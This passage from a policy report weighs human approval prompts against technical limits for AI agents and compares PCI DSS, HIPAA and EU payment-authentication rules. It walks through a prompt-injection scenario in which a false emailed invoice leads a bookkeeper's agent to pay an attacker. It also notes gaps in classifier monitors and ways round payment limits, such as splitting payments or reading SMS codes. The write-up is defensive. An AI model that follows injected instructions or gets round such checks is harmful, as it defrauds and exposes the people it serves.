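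Anthropic still recommends that users of auto mode review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March it wrote that for somebody who carefully checks every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The experiment suggests that few people are that careful for long. In Kiro's new review, the model approves routine actions, blocks those it classifies as unsafe and refers uncertain cases to the user.

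### What approval costs and how much it catches

A rough calculation shows why it matters which actions need approval. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent works all day, 220 days a year, and the bookkeeper spends five seconds on each approval request. If the agent asks before every action that changes something, it might make 120 requests a day, within the "dozens or hundreds" that Anthropic reports for developers. Suppose also that attacks and mistakes together produce ten harmful requests a year.

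The calculation uses the attention rates from Anthropic's experiment, 17% for the first 50 requests of the day and 5% for the other 70. The average is (50 × 17% + 70 × 5%) ÷ 120 = 10%.

The agent could instead ask for approval only for payments to new accounts, messages that send files to unfamiliar addresses, and permanent deletions. Suppose this produces six requests a day and covers eight of the ten harmful actions. The last column assumes that the bookkeeper spends 30 seconds on each request and notices half of the harmful ones. No study supports the 50% figure, which is included only to illustrate the effect of better attention.

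| | Ask about everything | Ask about three classes, same attention | Ask about three classes, closer attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 120 | 6 | 6 |
| Seconds per request | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| Time per year | 37 hours | 2 hours | 11 hours |
| Harmful requests that reach the bookkeeper | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Share noticed | 10% | 17% | 50% |
| Harmful requests stopped | 1 | 1.4 | 4 |

Asking for approval of fewer actions stops slightly more harm in a fraction of the time, even if the bookkeeper reads no more carefully than a tester at the start of a session. With attention at 17%, the three classes have to cover at least six of the ten harmful requests to match asking about everything. Digital Applied proposes choosing the classes by whether an action can be undone, which fits the bookkeeper's case quite well because a misfiled invoice is easy to correct, unlike a tax file that has been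 sent.

More importantly, six to nine of the ten harmful requests still go ahead in every column. Closer attention from the reviewer helps, and so do limits such as a mail login that cannot send messages, which remove harmful requests before they reach a person.

### The 900-euro payment

The false invoice is hard for every kind of reviewer to catch because paying it looks like part of the agent's task. The classifier in Anthropic's design would receive the bookkeeper's request to pay the invoices that are due and the agent's proposed transfer of 900 euros, but not the email. Anthropic concedes this weakness in a similar case, where the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found a job number in a database or made it up. The classifier would be much more likely to stop the agent from sending the tax file, because the default rules block sending internal data to a destination the user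 never mentioned.

A person looking at the phone has a similar problem. The name and amount are plausible, and nothing on the screen proves that the supplier doesn't exist. The request therefore has to draw attention to the one fact that distinguishes this payment from the others, which is that the money would go to a new account. A better design could work like this:

1. The agent prepares the transfer with a bank login that cannot release payments.
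2. The bank compares the account number with those that the bookkeeper has paid before. Ordinary payments to known accounts go into one list for the day, and a payment to a new account gets a request of its own.
3. The bank's app shows the recipient's name, the account number, the 900 euros and a notice that this is the first payment to the account. The agent has no access to the phone.
4. The bookkeeper asks the client whether the supplier is genuine, using a phone number from the firm's own records and not from the email.
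5. If the client doesn't know the supplier, the bookkeeper refuses. If nobody answers by the end of the next day, the request expires and the money stays where it is.

Step 4 exposes the fraud. It takes a few minutes, but only for new suppliers, and a small firm may not have many of those in a month. The fixed rule in step 2 keeps this manageable by picking out the few payments worth a phone call. A false invoice that used a genuine supplier's account number would get into the daily list, but the money would go to the supplier, not the attacker, and the client could ask for it back.

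The bookkeeper can't set up much of this alone, because the bank has to offer both the restricted login and the notice about new accounts.

### Approval or technical limits

The best argument for human approval is that some decisions depend on facts outside the computer. A firewall cannot check whether a client ordered new office chairs or whether a Facebook Marketplace seller wants a visitor that evening. Technical limits also have to permit whatever the job requires, so they don't prevent mistakes made with permitted tools, such as Operator's emails to the wrong person. A person who sees the recipient's name before the email is sent may notice the mistake.

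*How to Secure AI Agents* (2026), published by Docker, which sells sandboxes, argues that permission prompts are a matter of user experience and not a security control, because people either approve everything by reflex or give up on the agent. It favors isolation, which works without anyone's attention. The argument is strongest for coding agents, where a disposable environment can contain most of the damage. It is weaker for agents that work in a signed-in mailbox or bank account, which a sandbox doesn't protect.

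Most of the evidence favours limits over approval for any action that a rule can describe. Approval is worth keeping for the few decisions that need a person's knowledge, provided that something other than the agent triggers the request. Commercial pressure may weaken even this limited use of approval. According to Steele, OpenAI expects users to delegate more of their purchases to agents over time. People who have approved many correct orders will probably welcome the change.

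A minimum standard could require that the bank, not the agent, writes the approval request, that changing the amount cancels the approval, and that the action is refused if the user doesn't respond. An inspector can check all three. It is harder to check whether people read the requests, but a vendor could measure this by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request, as the researchers did with the 1,053 testers, and counting how many users refuse it.

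## Payment cards and health records: rules on stored data and separated networks

For two decades, card companies and the US health department have set security requirements that an inspector can check. The card industry's rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), bind firms by contract and prescribe most controls in detail. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds health organisations by statute and leaves them more choice over how to comply. Both sets of rules cover encryption of stored data. Both industries have had large breaches in which intruders used a valid login.

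### How the card standard binds a shop

Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006. The council writes PCI DSS, now at version 4.0.1, but does not punish firms that fail to comply. The card companies require banks that process card payments to make their merchants comply, and each bank writes that duty into its contracts with them. A few legislatures have gone further. Nevada law, for example, requires firms that accept cards to comply.

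Large merchants usually hire a council-approved outside assessor to examine their systems every year. Most small merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire. Its length depends on how they handle cards, so a web shop that sends customers to a payment provider's page answers far fewer questions than one that stores card numbers.

If a shop doesn't meet the card security rules, its bank can charge penalties, demand stricter assessments or stop processing its cards. The largest penalties tend to follow a breach. After intruders stole card data from the retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's two banks more than $13 million. The banks collected the money from Genesco, which sued Visa to get it back.

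### Why disk encryption is not enough for card numbers

The most effective rule on stored data is probably the one that bans merchants from keeping a card's security code or PIN, even in encrypted form, once the bank has authorised a payment. Merchants may keep the card number if they have a business reason, but they must make it unreadable wherever they store it. They can remove the middle digits, replace the number with a token that is useless elsewhere, store a one-way hash of it or encrypt it.

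Encrypting the whole disk no longer satisfies this rule for an ordinary server. According to WithPCI's web copy of the requirement, *3.5.1.2 Disk-level or partition-level encryption*, a merchant may rely on disk encryption alone only for removable media, such as a backup drive. On any other disk, the card number must also be made unreadable in another way. CipherStash's *Disk encryption alone stopped counting on March 31, 2025* gives the date this restriction became mandatory. CipherStash sells an alternative, encryption of individual database fields.

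Suppose a hotel keeps card numbers on a booking server with an encrypted disk. As on the bookkeeper's laptop, the data is readable from any account with permission to open the files while the server is running. WithPCI also reproduces the standard's guidance that disk encryption does not protect against an intruder who has got into a valid user account. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 3.5.1.2* explains that the limit applies to any encryption that automatically makes card numbers readable while a system runs, whatever the product is called.

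The hotel may keep the disk encryption but must also encrypt files, columns or fields, according to Wesley and Maiden, two consultants who assess firms against the standard. The booking program could then decrypt one guest's card number when it charges that guest, while someone who copied the database would get only encrypted numbers. An intruder who took over the booking program could still obtain the numbers one by one.

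### Fewer systems to assess

PCI DSS applies to systems that store, process or transmit card data, and to others that could affect their security. Oregon State University's *PCI DSS v4.0 Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2025) defines the card data environment to include computers that never handle card numbers but have unrestricted connectivity to ones that do.

If the hotel has 60 computers on one open network and only four of them handle cards, all 60 are in scope. The hotel then has to patch, configure and monitor the marketing department's laptops to the same standard as the booking server. If it moves the four to a separate network and a firewall blocks traffic from the rest, most of the other 56 drop out of scope. A few machines stay in scope, such as the firewall and the computer staff use to manage the four.

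The standard recommends this separation but does not require it. Firms do it because it makes compliance cheaper, and it also makes the card numbers harder to reach for an intruder on a marketing laptop. A firm that relies on the separation must have someone try to break through it at least once a year. Without that test, a firewall rule loosened for a printer could bring the hotel's whole network back in scope without anyone noticing.

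### Meeting an objective by other means

Since version 4.0, firms have been able to meet many PCI DSS requirements either by using a specified control (the defined approach) or by achieving a stated result in another way (the customised approach). WithPCI's *5.3.3 For removable electronic media, the anti-malware solution(s)* describes one such requirement. Under the defined approach, anti-malware software must scan a USB stick when somebody plugs it in, or continuously analyse how programs behave while it is connected. The customised objective is that malware cannot get into systems from removable media. A firm that has permanently disabled its USB ports might meet this objective without scanning USB sticks.

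A firm that uses the customised approach must document its control, analyse the risk and collect evidence that the control works. The assessor then has to design a test for it. This can easily cost more than buying the scanner. Firms that assess themselves cannot use this approach, so it mainly suits large companies with security teams.

PCI DSS also has an older exception for firms that cannot meet a requirement because of a genuine technical or business constraint. They can use a compensating control that provides a similar level of protection, but must justify it again at each yearly assessment.

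This arrangement answers part of the complaint that TechNet and other trade groups made to NIST about prescriptive rules for agents. A small firm gets a list it can follow, and a large one can depart from the list if it can prove that its own method works. But the firm chooses and pays the assessor who judges that proof.

### Encryption under HIPAA today

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first published the HIPAA Security Rule in 2003 and last revised it in 2013. The rule applies to health plans, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and business associates, which are outside firms that handle patient data for them. HHS's Office for Civil Rights investigates breaches and can impose penalties.

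Some of the rule's detailed specifications are "required" and others are "addressable". Encryption of stored patient data is addressable. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) explains that an organisation must first assess whether encryption is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If so, it must encrypt the data. If not, it must write down why and adopt an equivalent measure, if one is reasonable and appropriate.

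A small clinic in 2003 might have found encryption software too expensive and kept its server in a locked room instead. That was sensible at the time, but the clinic's written justification could still be on file 20 years later, when its operating system includes encryption at no extra charge.

A separate rule gives organisations a reason to encrypt anyway. If somebody steals patient data, the organisation has to notify the people affected and HHS, unless the data was encrypted in line with a particular NIST guide and the thief did not get the key. For a hospital that loses a laptop holding 50,000 records, this exemption is worth far more than the encryption costs.

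The exemption has a limit that matters for agents. According to HHS's 2016 guidance on ransomware, it applies if someone steals a switched-off laptop with full-disk encryption, but if malware reads the files while a user is logged in, the organisation may have to report a breach.

### The proposal to make encryption mandatory

In January 2025, HHS proposed to end the distinction between required and addressable specifications. Organisations would have to encrypt all electronic patient data, stored or in transit, with a few exceptions. HHS argues that this is a smaller change than it seems, because encryption is now cheap and built into most software, which already makes it reasonable for nearly everyone.

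The exceptions cover older equipment that cannot encrypt to current standards, patients who ask for their own records in unencrypted form, emergencies, and certain medical devices. An organisation that uses the exception for old equipment must have a written plan to move the data, and follow it. In HHS's example of a single flash drive, an organisation whose plan allows 30 days for moving the data would break the rule by taking a year. In each case the organisation must also adopt compensating controls, which its security official must approve and normally review at least once a year.

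HHS's fact sheet *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity* lists many other changes. The table shows those closest to the controls proposed for agents.

| Subject | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored data | Addressable | Required, with limited exceptions |
| Network segmentation | Not named | Required |
| Multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code | Not named | Required, with limited exceptions |
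| Testing | Periodic evaluation, with no fixed interval | Vulnerability scans every six months, and a penetration test and compliance audit every year |
| Outside firms that handle the data | A contract in which they promise safeguards | Also a yearly written check by an expert |

HHS illustrates network segmentation with a clinic whose payment terminals and medical records share a network. An intruder who breaks into a terminal can reach the records unless something separates the two. Its proposal would require separation but let each organisation decide how much, based on its risk analysis.

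Under the proposal, HHS would also expect organisations to list AI software that handles patient data in their technology inventory. Their risk analysis would have to consider how much data each tool can access and who receives its output. This is a useful start for agents, although an inventory does not limit what an agent can do.

### What it would cost, and who objects

HHS estimates that the proposal would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. It counts 822,600 health care sites, about a million business associates and some 742,000 employers whose health plans share data with them, so each would pay about $3,500 on average in the first year. A dental practice would presumably pay much less and a hospital much more. HHS gave no cost for encryption itself, because it considers encryption mostly an existing duty and could not estimate how much extra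 work organisations would have to do.

According to HHS, the rule would pay for itself if it reduced the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%. That percentage depends heavily on how many people would otherwise be affected. HHS's figures work out to a loss of about $500 per affected person, so covering the average yearly cost of $6.8 billion would take about 13.6 million fewer victims a year. That is about a third of the 42 million people affected in 2022, well above HHS's range. The calculation leaves out benefits that HHS could not measure, such as fewer interruptions to patients' care.

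AAMC's *Request for Rescission of Biden Administration’s Proposed Regulation on HIPAA Security* (2025), a letter from eight health care associations, calls the estimate "woefully inadequate". The associations object to the proposed deadline of about eight months after a final rule, and say that the cost could devastate access to care in rural areas. They also argue that HHS ignored a 2021 law that requires it to take an organisation's recognised security practices into account when enforcing the rule. The objections on cost and timing are plausible, especially for small hospitals. The claim that the measures would not meaningfully improve security is weaker, because the letter gives no evidence for it and doesn't discuss individual controls.

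About 100 organisations repeated the demand for withdrawal that December, in a letter published by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP, 2025). They support new cybersecurity standards in principle but want them to be flexible enough for very different providers.

The EHR Association, which represents makers of medical records software, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposed rule would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. HHS chose the phrase so that the rule would not go out of date. The association replies that firms would have to guess what compliance means, and that HHS already names NIST publications in its guidance on the breach notification exemption. It would prefer the rule to refer to a set of health care security practices that HHS maintains with industry. But HHS last updated the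 main publications in that set in 2023, so they could also become outdated.

### Where the proposal stands

HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on its proposed overhaul of the HIPAA Security Rule, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. It had planned to issue the final rule in May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a long-term action. Agencies use this category when they expect no action within 12 months, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people. The 2013 version therefore remains in force, and encryption is still addressable.

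Congress may act first. *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill* (Greig, 2026) reports that around the start of October the Senate unanimously passed a bill that would have HHS impose minimum standards on private health care organisations. The House had not yet acted on it. The version that the Senate's health committee approved would require encryption, multi-factor authentication and penetration tests, among other duties, according to *Senate Advances Bipartisan Health Care Cybersecurity Reform* by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It could also reduce penalties for organisations that had adopted recognised security practices before a breach.

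The American Hospital Association supports the bill and praised its grants for security measures, so money may matter to hospitals about as much as flexibility. The association also wants outside vendors to meet the same standards, because most reported breaches of health data came from hacks of organisations other than hospitals.

### Did the rules reduce breaches?

There is little good evidence that either regime has reduced breaches. Nearly every firm that takes cards has to follow PCI DSS, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. Many firms also don't fully comply. Verizon, which assesses firms against the standard, reported that the share in full compliance at an interim check fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019, then rose to 43.4% in 2020. Most of these firms had passed an earlier assessment, so many evidently let some controls lapse between yearly assessments.

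The retailer Target was certified as compliant with the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, according to its chief executive. About two months later, thieves began to steal some 40 million card numbers. They got in with a heating and cooling contractor's login, moved to the payment network and put malware on the tills. The malware read each card number from the till's memory, where it was briefly unencrypted. Better network separation might have stopped the thieves from reaching the tills, but encrypting stored card numbers could not have protected numbers taken before they were stored.

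Defenders of the standard reply that such firms were not compliant when they were breached. Verizon's investigators said in 2015 that none of the breached companies they had examined over ten years had been fully compliant at the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the standard has hundreds of requirements and an investigator looking after a breach will nearly always find one that the firm missed. The same firm might have passed if nobody had attacked it. A fairer test would compare how often compliant and non-compliant firms of similar size suffer breaches.

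According to HHS, health care breaches affecting at least 500 people rose from 302 in 2018 to 626 in 2022. Over the same period, the number of people affected by all reported breaches rose from 12.5 million to 42 million, with most of the increase in 2019. Healthcare Law Insights (2025) reports that large breaches affected 167 million people in 2023. The 2024 attack on the claims processor Change Healthcare alone exposed the data of about 190 million people. The intruders used stolen credentials on a remote-access service without multi-factor authentication.

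These numbers don't prove that the rule failed, because ransomware gangs became more active and more data moved online. The count also leaves out some cases in which encryption worked, since under the notification exemption, a hospital that loses a properly encrypted laptop doesn't have to report the loss.

Many organisations did not follow the rule. HHS audited 166 health care organisations and 41 business associates in 2016 and 2017. Only 14% of the health care organisations and 17% of the business associates were substantially meeting their duties on risk analysis, which is the basis for most of their other decisions under the rule. Organisations often assumed that a security product they had bought satisfied every requirement. According to MeriTalk's *HHS Moves to Boost HIPAA Cybersecurity Protections*, HHS's inspector general found in November 2024 that oversight of the audit programme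 had not been effective at improving security.

Research on encryption also gives some reason for caution. The economists Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker studied US hospitals from 2005 to 2008 and found no fall in publicised data losses among those that used encryption software. Losses through insider fraud and missing equipment were more common at these hospitals. The data is old, and hospitals that expected trouble may have been quicker to buy the software, but encryption would not be expected to help against insider fraud. HHS describes a medical centre employee who improperly viewed the records of more than 12,000 patients over seven months and sold some of the information to identity thieves.

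### Applying these rules to agents

Several features of these rules would suit a standard for agents. Scope reduction gives owners a financial reason to limit access. If the bookkeeper's agent ran on its own computer with only the invoice folder, an assessor could skip the laptop with the tax files. Similarly, a firm might be exempt from warning its clients after a prompt injection if tamper-proof logs showed that the agent had no permission to send anything out. Documented alternatives would help where a standard control breaks a necessary tool, provided each exception has an end date and somebody other than the owner checks it. The clinic with the locked server room shows what can happen otherwise. A bookkeeper working alone won't write a risk analysis, so the agent's vendor would have to provide one for a standard configuration.

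Encrypting stored data gives much less protection when an agent is authorised to read it. An agent that follows an injected instruction is in the same position as the medical centre employee. A rule that excused firms from notifying clients whenever the disk was encrypted would therefore excuse them from reporting the kind of theft that the bookkeeper has to fear. Agents can also undo scope reduction. If a client emails a card number and the agent reads the message, the number may end up in the agent's transcripts and on the model provider's servers, however carefully the firm has separated its networks. PCI DSS's rules on removing data are more useful for agents than its rules on encrypting it, because an agent that receives only the last four digits of a card cannot leak the rest. This works for card numbers, which an agent rarely needs in full, but not for a tax return that the agent has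 to read to do its job.

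## European payment law: approval tied to the amount and the payee

European payment law requires banks to obtain the payer's approval for most electronic payments. For online payments, the approval is valid only for a particular amount and payee. These requirements address the risk that an agent makes a payment its owner never wanted, which rules on stored card numbers do not prevent.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), usually called PSD2, requires payment providers such as banks to use strong customer authentication when a payer accesses an account online, starts an electronic payment or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) contains the technical rules, which have applied since September 2019. Because the duty falls on the provider, customers are protected even if they never change a setting.

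### Two factors and a code for one payment

Strong customer authentication combines at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the payer knows (a password), something only the payer has (a phone) and something the payer is (a fingerprint). These must be independent, so that a thief who learns the password does not also gain control of the phone. If both are used on the same device, the provider must keep them in separate secure environments and check for tampering.

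Suppose a customer uses a laptop to transfer 240 euros to a plumber. The regulation does not prescribe a technology, but with a typical banking app the payment works like this:

1. The customer signs in on the laptop and enters the amount and the plumber's account.
2. The bank receives the order and sends its details to the app on the customer's phone.
3. The phone shows the amount and the payee.
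4. The customer approves with a fingerprint. This unlocks a secret key on the phone, which the app uses to calculate a code from the amount, the payee and a number that the bank uses only once.
5. The bank checks the code against the order, makes the payment and never accepts that code again.

If malware on the laptop replaces the plumber's account with a thief's after step 4, the code no longer matches the order and the bank must refuse the payment, even if the customer notices nothing.

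If the malware changes the account in step 1, the bank receives the thief's account as the original order. The phone then shows the thief as the payee, and a customer who approves without reading produces a valid code. The link between code and payment therefore prevents later changes automatically, but earlier ones only if the customer reads the screen.

One code can also cover a batch of payments, but it is valid only for the total and the listed payees. When the final amount of a card payment is unknown, as with a hotel deposit, the code covers the amount the customer has agreed to let the bank block.

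### When a provider may skip authentication

Asking for two factors every time would be tiresome, so the regulation lets providers skip them for several kinds of payment:

- **Small online payments:** up to 30 euros each. The provider must also apply one of two further limits, counted since the last strong authentication. Either the earlier payments total no more than 100 euros, or there have been no more than five of them.
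- **Contactless payments in shops:** up to 50 euros each, with a running total of 150 euros or a count of five.
- **Trusted payees:** any amount, if the payer has put the payee on a list held by the bank. Creating or changing the list requires strong authentication.
- **Recurring payments:** the same amount to the same payee, after strong authentication for the first one.
- **Corporate payment systems:** dedicated systems for companies and other legal persons, if the authorities accept them as equally secure.
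- **Low-risk online payments:** up to a ceiling that depends on the provider's own fraud rate.

The fraud rate is the value of a provider's fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all its remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. Fraudulent payments count even if the provider recovers the money or the payment passed strong authentication.

| Largest payment the provider may exempt | Maximum fraud rate for cards | Maximum fraud rate for credit transfers |
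|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| 250 euros | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Suppose a bank's customers make 4 billion euros of online transfers in 90 days, of which 320,000 euros are fraudulent. The fraud rate is 0.008%, so the bank may exempt low-risk transfers of up to 250 euros. To reach the 500-euro ceiling, it would have to cut fraud to 200,000 euros. If fraud instead rose to 480,000 euros (0.012%) for two quarters in a row, the ceiling would drop to 100 euros. The bank could return to the 250-euro ceiling after one quarter with fraud back within the limit.

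Besides keeping its fraud rate low, the provider must score the risk of each payment in real time and authenticate the payer if it finds, for example, unusual spending, an unfamiliar device or signs of malware. Auditors check the method and the reported fraud rates every year. The auditor must be external in the first year and at least every three years after that.

This combines the two styles of regulation. The default is a prescriptive requirement that any bank can follow. A bank that can prove it keeps fraud low may interrupt its customers less often, which gives it a commercial reason to prevent fraud.

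### What happened to fraud

Fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) cost 4.2 billion euros in 2024, up from 3.5 billion in 2023, according to joint statistics from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank (EBA, 2025). The rate stayed at about 0.002% of the value of payments, or 2 euros in every 100,000. Credit transfer fraud rose 24% to 2.5 billion euros, and card fraud rose 4% to 1.3 billion (A&O Shearman, a law firm). Credit transfers have one of the lowest fraud rates, but they can be much larger than other payments (Payment Expert, 2025).

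The EBA concludes that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was meant to prevent, especially for card payments. An earlier joint report, summarised by The Paypers, also found less fraud among authenticated payments than among others, but the two groups differ in other ways that affect fraud. Providers are supposed to exempt only their safest payments, which should make authentication look less effective than it is. Other unauthenticated payments are riskier for reasons besides the lack of authentication. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) mentions card fraud rates 17 times higher in some cross-border payments, and European rules do not bind banks outside Europe. The evidence supports the conclusion that authentication reduces card fraud, but does not show precisely by how much.

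Shops also lose some legitimate sales when a customer can't authenticate because their phone is dead, or gives up. The regulation requires providers to record fraud and their use of each exemption, but not abandoned purchases, so the official figures show the benefit of authentication more clearly than the lost sales.

Lost sales could cancel out the savings from authentication. Suppose authentication cuts fraud at an online shop from 0.13% of sales to 0.03%, which saves 1 euro per 1,000 euros sold. If the shop earns a 10% margin, losing 1% of its sales would reduce its profit by the same amount. The shop bears that loss itself, while the bank may get much of the saving.

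### Fraud that the payer approves

The EBA reports that criminals increasingly manipulate payers. For instance, a caller pretends to be from the bank's security team and persuades a customer to move savings to a "safe" account. The customer approves the payment with their own phone and fingerprint, and the screen shows the actual amount and payee. The resulting code shows that the customer agreed to the payment, but not whether they were deceived about the reason for it.

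The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation makes payment providers more responsible for detecting such fraud. The Council of the EU's *Confirmation of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2026) requires the payer's provider to monitor each payment before making it, and the payee's provider to monitor it before releasing the money. If the payer's provider cannot show that both did this, it must refund the payment unless the payer acted fraudulently. Providers must also share data about suspected fraudsters.

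Providers will also be liable for some fraudulent payments that the payer authorised. If a website host knew about the illegal content that led to such a payment and did not remove it promptly, the host must compensate the provider.

Under the new text, a customer who wants to raise a spending limit or change contact details online will have to pass strong authentication. The same principle would suit agents, because an agent that can widen its own allowlist or raise its own payment limit is not really constrained by either.

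The regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. At the start of November, Parliament had yet to hold its second reading. Its economic committee had approved the agreed text in May by 50 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). Finologee, a banking software vendor, says most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, which means autumn 2028 at the earliest.

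### Payments started by agents

Current and planned rules both exempt payments that the payee starts without the payer's involvement, such as a monthly phone bill under a standing agreement. If an agent's purchases counted as such payments, the agent could keep buying things without its owner approving each purchase.

Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that purchases made by agents would not count as merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) under the Council's text. A customer who tells an agent to buy something has started the payment, and has usually given permission to the agent rather than to the shop. The customer could still give the shop a standing mandate, but would have to pass strong authentication if the mandate were set up remotely with the payment provider involved. This is one practitioner's reading of a text that no court has yet applied, but it follows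 the wording closely.

On that reading, the customer must approve each purchase unless another exemption applies. The low-value exemption won't cover much, since the average purchase through Muse is more than $200, according to a Meta figure cited in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026).

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, expects owners to set limits on their agents' payments in advance. Its paper *Agentic Payments* (2026) describes mandates that cap the amount or restrict the means of payment, much like a direct debit mandate. It notes that agents still make only a small share of payments. A cap in the agent's own software would not by itself release the payer's bank from its duty to authenticate the payer.

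When an agent pays by card, the shop and the bank can't see what the customer allowed it to do. They can see that an agent bought a 600-euro bicycle, for example, but not that the customer had asked for one under 300 euros. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for cards, is developing a way to share such permissions, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

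Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Some banks are acting before rules are in place. The Royal Bank of Canada has decided to keep customers' own agents out of its online banking, as PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026) reports.

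### The 900-euro invoice under these rules

A bank in the EU would normally have to require further confirmation of the transfer, unlike the bank in the original attack on the bookkeeper. The false invoice is for 900 euros, which exceeds both the 30-euro limit and the 500-euro low-risk ceiling, the highest allowed even for banks with the least fraud. The supplier is new, so it is not a trusted payee and the payment is not part of a recurring series. The agent could fill in the transfer, but the bookkeeper would then be asked to approve it on their phone.

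The bank must also end an online session after five minutes without activity. The bookkeeper would therefore have to sign in each morning before the agent could start, but the agent could then keep the session open by clicking.

An attacker could try to stay under the limits by requesting many payments of 30 euros. If the bank applies the low-value exemption using the running total, four such payments (120 euros) could go through before it has to authenticate. If it uses the number of payments instead, six (180 euros) could go through. The total or count resets each time the bookkeeper approves a genuine payment, so the attacker could then repeat the process. The bank's fraud monitoring might notice the pattern, and the bank can choose not to use the exemption.

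The protection also depends on keeping the agent away from the second factor. Some people have their text messages copied to their laptop. If the bank sends its codes by text, an agent with access to the whole laptop could read the code and type it in, and the bookkeeper might never see the amount or the payee. Approving the payment with a fingerprint on the phone avoids this problem.

The bookkeeper might also approve the morning's three invoices as one batch. The law permits this, but the false supplier then appears in a list with two genuine ones. Adding the supplier to the trusted payees would be worse, since later invoices of any size could then go through without approval. Requests to add a trusted payee therefore deserve more care than payment requests.

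European law also offers a better arrangement than giving the agent a full bank login. Banks must provide an interface for licensed payment services. One kind of service can read the balance and the last 90 days of transactions, normally no more than four times a day when the customer isn't present, and the customer must authenticate again after 180 days. Another kind can place a payment order, which the customer then approves with the bank. If the agent's vendor held the right licences or worked with a firm that did, the agent could check the balance and prepare payments but not release them.

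Even the name check would not expose the false supplier, because the attacker can put the account holder's real name on the invoice. The bookkeeper would still have to ask the client.

### Could other approvals depend on measured error rates?

A similar rule for agents might let a vendor with a low error rate ask for approval less often. The table applies the parts of the payment rule to an agent that sends emails.

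| Payment rule | Possible rule for an agent's emails | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fraudulent payments | Number of emails with the wrong recipient or the wrong file | Customers notice missing money, but may never notice a leak |
| Value of all remote payments of the same type | Number of all emails of the same type | Vendors would have to log and classify every email in the same way |
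| Rolling period of 90 days | 90 days, starting again when the vendor changes the model | Frequent updates leave little data on each version |
| Ceiling in euros | Limits by recipient and content | A leaked tax file has no obvious price |
| Yearly audit | Outside review of a random sample | Reviewers would have to read private mail |

A single user could not supply enough data. To be 95% confident that an agent makes fewer than one error in 10,000 actions, a tester would need about 30,000 consecutive error-free actions. A bookkeeper who makes 1,000 payments a year would need 30 years to reach that number. A large vendor might collect that many actions in a day, and people could check 30,000 emails in 250 hours at 30 seconds each. But the average error rate across all customers may be a poor guide to the rate for a bookkeeper whose mailbox is full of strangers' invoices.

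Attackers make past error rates a less reliable guide to future ones. An agent could make few errors for a quarter, then fail thousands of times in a week after an attacker finds a prompt injection that works. Banks also face new kinds of fraud, but waiting two quarters before withdrawing an exemption would be far too slow for an agent. A vendor would have to restore approval requests as soon as errors rose, and customers would have to report errors quickly.

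Errors would be easiest to measure for actions that users can see and undo, such as filing an invoice in the wrong folder, because the vendor could count how often users reverse them. Approval matters least for these actions. For other actions, the most useful part of the European rule to copy is probably the 500-euro ceiling, above which a bank cannot exempt a payment as low-risk, however good its record. Similarly, a vendor with a good record could let its agent send routine replies without asking, but the agent would always need the user's approval to send a client's tax file to a new address.

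## Connected devices and software: minimum requirements set by law

Payment law applies to banks, so it protects the bookkeeper's account but not the mailbox or the files on the laptop. Product law can require manufacturers to meet security requirements before they sell a device or program. Britain began with three requirements for smart devices. The European Union has a much longer list, which will apply from December 2027 to most software sold there, including many agents.

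### From thirteen guidelines to three rules

In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras and smart speakers. Manufacturers had shipped many of these devices with the same password on every unit. In 2016, criminals used such passwords to take over huge numbers of devices and knock large websites offline.

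The code had 13 guidelines on subjects including passwords, updates, credential storage and the deletion of personal data. In 2020 ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a fuller version as the standard EN 303 645. It splits the guidelines into more than 60 provisions that a laboratory can test one by one.

The British Parliament gave ministers the power to make such requirements binding in the UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* (2022). Ministers used it for only three, which took effect on 29 April 2024:

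- **Passwords:** each device must have its own password or let the user choose one.
- **Flaws:** the manufacturer must publish a contact for people who find a security flaw, and say when they can expect a reply.
- **Updates:** the manufacturer must state how long the device will receive security updates.

The last rule sets no minimum period, so a manufacturer that promises only a few months of updates can still comply.

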